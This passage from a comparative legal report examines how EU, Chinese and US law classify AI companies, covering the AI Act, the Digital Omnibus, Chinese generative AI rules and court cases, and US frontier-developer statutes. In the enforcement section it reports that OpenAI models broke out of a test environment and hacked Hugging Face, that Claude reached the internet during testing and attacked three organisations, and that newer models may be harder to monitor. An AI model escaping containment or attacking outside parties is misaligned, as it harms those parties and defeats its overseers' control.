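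The Commission expects few modifiers to face either set of duties at present, but more as companies use more compute to modify models. In its answers to common questions, it describes such cases as "exceptional". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that critics find the threshold both too narrow and too broad, since fine-tuning that uses little compute can strip out a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, while a company could use a great deal of compute to teach a model another language without making it noticeably riskier.

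The high threshold also gives the many firms that fine-tune models a reason to oppose lowering it. If the Commission wanted to catch dangerous modifications that use little compute, adding a test based on what a modification does would probably work better than lowering the threshold.

### What signing the Code of Practice buys

The Act lets companies show compliance through a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

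If a company signs the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows it, and may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company can also decline individual chapters, but it then loses the easier way to show compliance on those subjects. The AI Office promised that during the first year it would not treat a signatory still implementing the Code as having broken it.

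A company that signs the Code gains a stake in the category "provider of a general-purpose AI model". It organises its documents, risk assessments and dealings with the AI Office around the Code's version of the duties. If legislators abolished the category, some of the money spent on this would be wasted, and the company would lose an established relationship with its regulator. In Pierson's account, investments of this kind make a rule harder to abandon.

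The lock-in effect is probably modest so far. A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities and guards them against theft would want to do much of this under any law, so only part of the cost depends on the EU category. The Code is also meant to serve only until European standards bodies produce harmonised standards, which will offer companies a stronger legal benefit, a presumption that they comply. Companies will then have to adapt to the standards, although the category will stay the same.

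### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the first revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, before most of the Act applied. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and Parliament adopted the text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 16 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July. The regulation entered into force three days later, less than a week before the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to begin.

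| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Prohibited practices | The list of 2024 | Two more from 2 December 2026 |
| Relief for smaller firms | Small and medium-sized firms | Some of it extends to slightly larger firms |
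| Machinery | The AI Act overlapped with machinery safety law | No overlapping rules |
| Provider, deployer and general-purpose AI model | The definitions of 2024 | The same definitions |

Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) lists two new prohibitions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the Omnibus deal banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and using AI to create child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Omnibus also clarified where the AI Office is the only supervisor.

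Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She had argued before the Omnibus that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she thinks the EU only gained time. The institutions presented the delay as a way to avoid legal uncertainty while standards and support measures were unfinished. They wanted to make compliance easier for providers while keeping the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach.

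The institutions had a good reason for the delay. A software firm that wants to prove its hiring tool is safe needs standards that explain what to test, and Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 most of the main standards were still working drafts. The draft on risk management alone had drawn more than 400 requests for reconsideration. Unfinished standards justify a later date, but a later date doesn't resolve Raposo's complaint that the duties themselves are excessive.

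Because of the delay, until December 2027 the Act does not require the retailer to tell the rejected applicant that an AI system helped decide on her application, or the software firm to have examined its data for age bias. Older laws, including those on discrimination, still apply.

The Omnibus is weak evidence of lock-in. Lawmakers could have amended any part of the Act and left its categories alone, but they don't seem to have kept the definitions of "provider" and "deployer" because switching to ones they preferred would cost too much. They may have thought the existing definitions were sound. The new dates may also keep the categories easier to change for longer, since a firm with sixteen more months to comply has less reason to hire auditors and rewrite contracts now.

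The delay didn't apply to the duties for general-purpose models, so companies had to adapt to the newer set of categories first. Officials are also preparing for the older set. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was inviting comments on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out from December 2027.

### Enforcement reaches the edge of the category

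On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Acting through the AI Office, it can, for example, demand documents, test models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It first used these powers later that month, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that leading developers had received requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

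By then two incidents had tested the new rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

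Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked for more in November. According to a spokesperson's account relayed by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

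On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development before release. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

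The Commission's rule about lifecycles may help it here. If a company tested a new version built from the same pre-training run as a model it already sold, the guidelines treat the two as one model already on the market, so the duty to assess its risks would cover the test. If the company tested an entirely new, unreleased model, the lawyers' objection is much stronger. The Act's recitals make a company responsible once it places such a model on the market, but that is of little use to an organisation the model has already hacked. The guidelines also treat internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, but a safety test fits that description poorly.

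The first court case may shape the category for a long time. If the court accepted the Commission's reading of "lifecycle", that reading would go from non-binding guidance to an authoritative interpretation that officials could no longer withdraw. If the court rejected it, developers could experiment with unreleased models outside the Act unless the legislature changed the definition.

Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urge EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including those about compute. Without such checks, whether a company has to notify the Commission depends largely on its own compute estimate.

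### Agents that cross many uses

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out with little human involvement between steps. Neither the Act nor the draft standards define the term. Nannini and colleagues think legislators left it out deliberately, since the Act's definition of an AI system already covers "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. On their reading, an agent is an AI system and is regulated separately from the model inside it. The company that makes the model owes the duties for models, the company that makes the agent owes any duties for systems, and a company that makes both owes both.

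The division between provider and deployer is harder to apply to a general office agent. Suppose the retailer from the hiring example subscribes to one. On Monday the retailer is a deployer using the agent to answer customers' questions, and the main duty is to make clear that they are dealing with AI. On Tuesday the retailer asks it to rank job applications, which is a high-risk use. Somebody must now take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system, although the software is the same.

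According to Nannini and colleagues, the agent company can either exclude hiring from the agent's purposes, both in its contracts and by technical means, or build the agent to meet the strictest requirements any foreseeable use would trigger. If it does neither, it risks becoming the provider of a high-risk system because of what a customer did, or at least having to help the customer comply.

Excluding hiring from the agent's permitted uses is cheaper. If the retailer uses the agent for hiring anyway, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider, just as it would if the retailer used an ordinary office chatbot that way.

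Article 25 is written for cases in which a person or company changes an AI system's purpose, but an agent may change it itself. If the retailer tells the agent to fill a vacancy in its Lyon shop, the agent might collect applications, score them and send rejections, though no one asked it to rank the applicants. A court could hold that the retailer's instruction already included a hiring purpose, or that the agent company should have foreseen and prevented the use.

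Nannini and colleagues identify the related problem of deciding when an agent's changing behaviour amounts to a substantial modification of the system. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. They advise agent companies to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it affects.

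The one-third rule doesn't help with agents, because a company can build an agent without further training. It connects the model to a browser, a payment system and a store of past conversations, and writes instructions. These additions may change what the model can do far more than fine-tuning would, but they don't count towards the threshold because they use no training compute. The AI Office has confirmed that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in a decision to designate it as a model with systemic risk. Designation would place the extra duties on the model's maker, even if another company had added the tools.

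Other scholars, whose work Nannini and colleagues summarise, argue that AI agents fit poorly with the Act's assumptions that a system is a distinct product with a stable level of risk and that each company keeps one role. That criticism is fair, but it hasn't led to pressure to rewrite the definitions, partly because "provider" and "deployer" are broad enough to cover almost any arrangement. So far, the definitions have stayed the same while the systems they apply to have changed.

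In early 2026 the AI Office had no specific guidance on agents and described its views as preliminary. According to Uuk, on 16 November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society groups advise the Commission, discussed agents as a possible subject for its work. Until the Commission issues guidance, an agent company's terms of use will often determine whether the company or its customer bears a provider's duties, and a small retailer has little power to negotiate those terms.

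## China's categories, 2006–2026

China regulates AI companies mainly through rules that government agencies issue without a vote in the legislature. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is the lead agency and has written several such rules with other ministries since 2022. The categories in these rules draw on two older bodies of law. One sets out when an online service must compensate people for harm its users cause, and the other makes the service responsible to the state for the content it carries.

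### Two kinds of responsibility

The first kind of category began in copyright law. In *Regulations on Protection of the Right of Communication through Information Network*, China's State Council (2006) gave conditional protection to the "network service provider". Its four classes, which include hosts, search services and companies that only transmit material, are much the same as those in the American copyright rule of 1998. A host pays no compensation if it leaves the work unaltered, has no reason to know that the work infringes copyright, earns nothing directly from it and removes it on written notice. The host must also forward the notice to the user and restore the work if the user replies with initial proof that it is lawful.

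Later laws extended the category beyond copyright. Xiao Ma lists the Tort Liability Law, which had a single provision on the subject, as one step. The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since 2021, has four articles on the subject (1194 to 1197), which cover every kind of civil right. If the video with the pop song and the false accusation of theft appeared on a Chinese site, the record label and the neighbour could both send a notice. If the site failed to act in time, it would share liability with the user for the additional harm. It would also be liable without any notice if it knew or should have known about the violation.

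At least one court has read the notice rule in Article 1195 in the services' favour. Asia IP's *Rules for determining civil liability of online platforms for IP infringement* describes a dispute in which Solta sued the search company Baidu for refusing its request to remove a video. The court dismissed the claim, holding that the rule exempts providers from liability and does not create it, so a site that ignores a complaint is liable only if the user did something unlawful.

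The four classes of 2006 were hard to apply to new products well before generative AI. The messaging app WeChat lets other companies run small applications, called Mini Programs, inside it. In a widely discussed case, the question was whether the Mini Programs platform merely provided automatic access and transmission, and whether it had to act on takedown notices. Shuanghui Wang (2022) argues that the platform should not be classified simply as an access service.

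The second kind of responsibility concerns content control. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020, distinguish producers, platforms and users. A producer is anyone who "produces, reproduces and releases" content, and a platform transmits it. Platforms may not spread listed illegal content, which ranges from subversion to slander. They must inspect what appears even if no one has complained, and when they find something illegal they must act at once, keep records and report it. A Chinese video site therefore has some protection against private claims, but the state also requires it to do the kind of general monitoring that EU law forbids governments to demand.

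### One category, then three, then one again

The agencies' first rule to reach AI companies concerned recommendation algorithms and took effect in March 2022. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, covers anyone who uses certain types of algorithm to provide information online. The types include personalised feeds, search filters, the dispatching of work and, even in 2022, "generative or synthetic" algorithms. The rule puts all these companies in a single category, the service provider. A provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise society must file details with the regulator within ten working days of launch, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

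Later in 2022 the agencies wrote separate rules for "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates or edits text, voices, images, video or virtual scenes. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) are dated 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took effect in January 2023. Article 23 defines three roles: service providers, who offer the service; technical supporters, who give those providers technical support; and users, who make or publish things with the service.

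Only the service provider must verify users' identities, review inputs and outputs, label the outputs and handle complaints. The provider and the technical supporter must both manage training data properly, review their algorithms regularly and file them. The filing procedure is the one the algorithm provisions created, according to the translation on CYRILLA, a database of internet laws.

Suppose the software firm from the hiring example offers the public an app that writes job applications, using another company's model through an interface. Under the deep synthesis rules, the firm is the service provider and the model company is probably its technical supporter. If the app writes something illegal, the software firm is responsible for catching it.

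The next rule dropped this division. The draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), dated 11 April and translated by DigiChina, made anyone offering generation services responsible as the producer of the content, expressly including companies that supply an interface through which others generate text or images. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued on 10 July, kept both points. Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", and Article 22 counts supply through an interface as providing a service. The Interim Measures do not use the term "technical supporter".

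| Rule | The software firm with the public app | The model company behind the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions, March 2022 | Provider | No separate category |
| Deep synthesis provisions, January 2023 | Service provider | Technical supporter |
| Interim Measures, August 2023 | Provider, responsible as a content producer | Provider, with the same responsibility |

In seven months the model company went from a supporting role to full responsibility for the content, though the agencies repealed nothing. Both rules cover question-and-answer systems, so the company is a technical supporter under one and a provider under the other. The Interim Measures have no rule for dividing responsibility between two providers of the same app, while the EU Act at least addresses this in Article 25. The two companies presumably settle it by contract.

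The category "producer" came from the content-control rules. On a social network, the person who posts is the producer, and the platform is responsible for what it lets through. A chatbot's answer has no such person behind it unless the law treats the user as its author, so Article 9 treats the company as the author. This closes a gap in content control but leaves open whether the company is also the author when a private person sues.

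### What ninety days of consultation changed

The agencies revised their draft substantially in the ninety days before issuing the final text. The April draft applied to research and development as well as services, but Article 2 of the final Interim Measures covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

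The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires only effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability. The agencies dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and replaced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan with penalties under existing laws. According to the Library of Congress (2023), they also deleted the requirement that providers ask users for their real identities. This deletion had limited effect because the deep synthesis provisions still contain the same requirement and cover most of the same services.

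Two changes in wording drew less attention at first but turned out to matter. The draft used both "products" and "services" for generative AI, while the final text uses only "services". The agencies also added "interim" to the title.

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures largely don't cover the rejected job applicant. The retailer has no provider duties because it uses the hiring tool internally and offers no generative service to anyone. It is at most a "user", and China has no general equivalent of the EU's deployer. The software firm is covered only if a tool sold just to employers counts as a service to the public, which the text leaves unclear. The measures require providers to prevent age discrimination, but that helps the applicant only if one of the companies involved is a provider. Otherwise she would have to rely on other laws, such as the personal information law.

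### Who makes the picture?

Copyright owners brought the first court cases. Xinchuanghua, a Shanghai company with rights in the Japanese superhero Ultraman, won two suits against AI image services in 2024, on quite different grounds.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled first, on 8 February (Ma, Xu and Wu 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). The defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator, and prompts that mentioned Ultraman produced pictures substantially similar to the protected character. According to *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues 2026), the court held that the website itself had infringed the copyright, without asking what the company knew or could control, or what part the user had played. It considered fault only when assessing damages. Ran and colleagues think this may amount to strict liability.

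The second case concerned a platform run by Hangzhou Shuimu. Its users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt a large image model to a particular character or style. Others could then use these models to generate new Ultraman images. The first ruling came in September 2024 and the appeal ruling on 30 December, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*.

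The Hangzhou court found that the users had decided what to generate and for whom, so the platform was not a direct infringer. It also held that a provider cannot fully control what its models generate and has no general duty to screen everything in advance. But the platform was liable for contributory infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. The court considered the nature of the service, how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was and how widely it might spread, how the platform made money, and what it had done to prevent misuse. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court rejected the platform's safe harbour defence. It refused to order the removal of every Ultraman image, since users might store some for private study or another lawful purpose.

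The facts explain much of the difference. In the Guangzhou case the user supplied a name and the service supplied the face and costume, while in the Hangzhou case the user supplied the pictures. A court could reach both results with a single rule that a service infringes directly only when it contributes the infringing part itself. The Ninth Circuit similarly asked what Roommates.com had added to its users' profiles. But the Guangzhou court does not seem to have reasoned this way, so a company whose service resembles neither case can't tell which test it will face.

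A third ruling favours the fault approach. On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District court in Shanghai decided a case about Medusa, a character from a Chinese fantasy series. It held the user liable for direct infringement and cleared the platform, which had a complaint mechanism and copyright clauses in its user agreement, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The guide describes the principles in the three cases as "consistent", which overstates how well the Guangzhou ruling fits with the others, but the two later judgments do look for fault.

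The fault test places the platform between a host and a producer. The platform must do more than respond to notices, as a host would, because the Hangzhou court expected it to prevent infringement. It is less exposed than a producer, who would be liable for the picture however careful it had been. The test's weakness is that modest precautions may satisfy it. If a complaint button and a contract clause clear the platform, the copyright owner must pursue a user who may be hard to find and unable to pay.

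### A chatbot's promise

The ruling that dealt most directly with classification arose from a chatbot's false information about a university campus. A man named Liang received the information on 29 June 2025 after asking about university admissions. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. After Liang gave it the university's own admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

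The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, sets out the reasoning. The court held that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own. The offer did not bind the company either, because the company had not used the model to set or convey its intentions and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. The court also found that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer.

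This part of the ruling may matter for AI agents, which none of the three agency rules of 2022 and 2023 defines. A shop that sets up an agent to approve refunds uses it to convey the shop's own decisions, so the reasoning that protected the chatbot company might not protect the shop.

The court then decided what the chatbot was. The Civil Code has a strict product liability rule in Article 1202 and an ordinary fault rule in Article 1165. The court chose Article 1165 because the Interim Measures regulate generative AI as a "service". It added four reasons for not treating the chatbot as a product:

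- The service has no specific use and no workable standard for quality inspection.
- The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in itself.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates.
- Strict liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

The first two reasons are reasonable for a general chatbot, though the first would be weaker for a tool sold to give medical advice. The third is less convincing, because strict liability exists partly to help injured people who struggle to prove what a maker could have foreseen, and the company is still better able than its users to reduce errors. The fourth is an industrial policy choice, as the judges openly stated. Judge Xiao Wan, who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade tribunal, wrote in the newspaper that heavy liability at an early stage could have a chilling effect,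 while a fault rule can develop with the technology.

Fault then depended on three duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where serious interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, so it was not at fault. Liang had also failed to prove that he suffered any loss or that the false answer had influenced his application.

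Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, distinguishes in the same report between a duty of result and a duty of means. Under the first, a provider is at fault whenever it generates prohibited content. Under the second, which covers ordinary errors such as a false answer about a campus, it only has to make reasonable efforts. The two duties correspond to the two older bodies of law. Content control has brought something close to strict responsibility into private claims, but only for material the state forbids.

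A drawback of the third duty is that the industry's usual practice sets the standard, so if every company does little about errors, doing little is enough. The court did allow for higher standards elsewhere, and CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that services for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet heightened technical requirements. The lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons who wrote it consider it an open question what would happen if a false answer caused a death or mental harm.

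Hathaway's point about the order of cases applies well here. The court could have dismissed the suit simply because Liang had lost nothing. Instead, it settled the classification in a case where the claim was small, no injury was proven, and strict liability would have looked excessive. The judges might have read the same statute differently if the first claimant had been the parent of a dead child. Neither side appealed, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning.

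Sixth Tone reported the decision as one about developers, but the company had both developed the model and operated the chatbot, so the court did not have to decide what a company that only developed the model would owe. The old distinction between service providers and technical supporters therefore remains unresolved in private law.

A company's legal classification matters less when the company itself commits the wrong. In May 2026 China Daily reported that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court had ordered two generative AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for using AI to mass-produce fake product endorsements on the platform (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*). The court applied unfair competition law, under which the companies could hardly blame their users.

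### Rules meant to be temporary

China's three rules created three different sets of categories in under eighteen months, while the EU took more than three years to agree on one act. The speed helped when the agencies found the April 2023 draft too broad, because they could rewrite it by July without negotiating with a parliament. The agencies also interpret their own rules. The algorithm provisions reserve that power to the CAC and its partner ministries, whereas in the EU the Court of Justice's interpretation prevails over the European Commission's guidelines.

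The agencies have added rules more often than they have replaced them. The Interim Measures left the deep synthesis provisions in force, and the Hangzhou court was still applying the Interim Measures more than two years after they took effect. This layering makes the older definitions harder to remove because newer rules depend on them. Measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, identify the companies they cover by reference to all three earlier rules. Draft interim measures on human-like companion services, which the CAC published in December 2025, again place the main duties on a "provider".

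The legislature has not resolved the overlaps. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, but it states general policy on research, ethics and risk monitoring and defines no class of AI company. A general AI law would have forced a choice between the definitions. The State Council included one in its 2023 legislative plan but not in its 2025 plan.

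The filing procedure may be the most entrenched element. In 2022 the algorithm provisions took a phrase about influencing public opinion and mobilising society from older rules on security assessments and attached the filing duty to it. The deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures both repeat the phrase and refer companies to the same procedure. According to Asia Growth Partners' consultancy page *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, the labelling measures do too. Companies must also display their filing numbers on their websites and apps.

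The Hangzhou court gave companies another reason to value the filing system when it counted the chatbot company's completed security filings and assessments as evidence of reasonable care. Companies that have filed would now lose that advantage in court if the procedure were abolished. In Pierson's terms, the procedure is acquiring beneficiaries, although the regulator created it to supervise companies.

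The terms have been less decisive. Every AI rule since 2022 uses "provider", but its coverage has changed, most clearly for companies that supply a model through an interface. "Producer" has a settled meaning for the regulator but much less force in private suits. The court in Hangzhou held that the platform was not a direct infringer for the Ultraman images its models generated, though it would have been if Article 9 also decided private suits.

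"Service" has had the opposite history. The agencies used the word in a temporary rule about supervision, and a court then relied on it to choose between two articles of the Civil Code, which only the legislature can amend. If a later measure called chatbots products, the court's reasoning would lose the wording it started from, but the court's four other reasons would remain, and other judges could by then have adopted them.

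## The US "frontier developer", 2023–2026

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since written the threshold into law, and a federal bill would do the same. In all four texts, it defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than that amount of compute.

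### One number in seven texts

| Text | Compute line | Further test | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026 |
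| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26, counting later training | Revenue above $500 million for the "large" class | In force |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Revenue and AI spending, in two steps | Introduced in the House |

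President Biden's order set a reporting rule for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to the clause quoted by Data Center Dynamics. The order gave no reason for either threshold. Both were placeholders until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, which it had not done when Trump revoked the order. None of the later texts in the table kept the lower threshold for biology.

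Within months, California's legislature was considering a bill that used the larger number. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of "covered models" to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the definition, which required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the compute figure matched Biden's.

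The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the fullest explanation of the threshold. It put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the threshold, so the bill would at first have covered no existing model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had described the threshold as out of reach for all but a handful of entities. Because no one had experience with models at that level, the threshold was a guess about where serious danger might begin.

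The Assembly committee acknowledged that the compute threshold was a guess and could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model capable of catastrophic harm. Alternatively, 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and in five years the regulator would still be testing them while developers trained models a thousand times larger. The committee's amendments let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold.

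The committee also doubted the bill's rule on who is responsible for a model after another company modifies it. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become responsible for it. Below that threshold, the original developer would have stayed responsible. But OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures, or about 65 million times as many.

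Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and which used the same 10^26 threshold.

### What California changed and other states copied

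SB 53 attaches much lighter duties to the number than SB 1047 did, which probably explains the governor's signature better than any change of mind about compute. It mostly requires companies to publish and report things. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text, which also altered the definition in three ways:

- It dropped the cost test.
- It counted compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original training run.
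- It created a class of "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million, who owe most of the duties.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for those who modify existing models. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach 10^26 operations. The software firm that adapts another company's model for hiring is therefore outside the category unless its own compute reaches that threshold, whereas in the EU it could in principle become a provider.

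The California legislature explained in its findings why it wanted a threshold, but not why it chose this one. It wrote that legislation should track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening the smaller companies behind them. It also conceded Newsom's earlier objection, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

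SB 53 defines a foundation model in almost exactly the words that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and gave up in negotiations that December. The definition is now law in three American states.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and it also covered some models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE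 Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's SB 53. Its findings use California's phrase "wildfire forecasting and prevention" to describe AI's potential, and its definitions of foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer match California's almost word for word. But New York left out the finding about tracking the frontier, the only passage in SB 53 that explains why the law should single out the largest models. New York also kept some provisions of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, where California allows 15 days.

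Illinois followed in July 2026. The engrossed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, opens with the same definitions and has no findings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law built on one "core regulatory template". Illinois also requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers by an independent third party, which neither of the other two laws does.

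A separate bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website uses the same number to protect developers rather than to regulate them. It would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. A model would count as a frontier model if its training either took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million. Companies usually prefer to stay under a regulatory threshold, but this bill would give them a reason to exceed it.

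A legal category can become entrenched when states copy one another, as happened in New York. Its legislature passed a workable category of its own, then gave it up for California's. Hochul's wish for a uniform rule, backed by a veto threat, is enough to explain the change. Compliance costs can hardly explain it, because SB 53 was less than three months old and not yet in force when she signed the RAISE Act. Both texts contained the 10^26 figure, so it was never in dispute.

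The 10^26 figure may have spread so easily because nobody had a better one. Legislators could adopt it without defending it, but would have had to defend 3 × 10^25 or 10^27. The result is partly circular, because SB 53 calls for California officials to align with any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes when they review its definitions, and the drafters in Congress took theirs from the states.

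### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill on AI in June 2026. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) write in *US Federal* that its sections on frontier models "borrow heavily" from the California and New York laws. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a revised version of those sections as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

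The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, instead of 10^26. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the correct number. The bill's cross-references also point to lettered definitions, although the definitions are numbered, presumably because an earlier draft used letters.

The tiers depend on revenue and AI spending as well as compute. Both financial measures include a company's affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months. AI spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company records it in its accounts.

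| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
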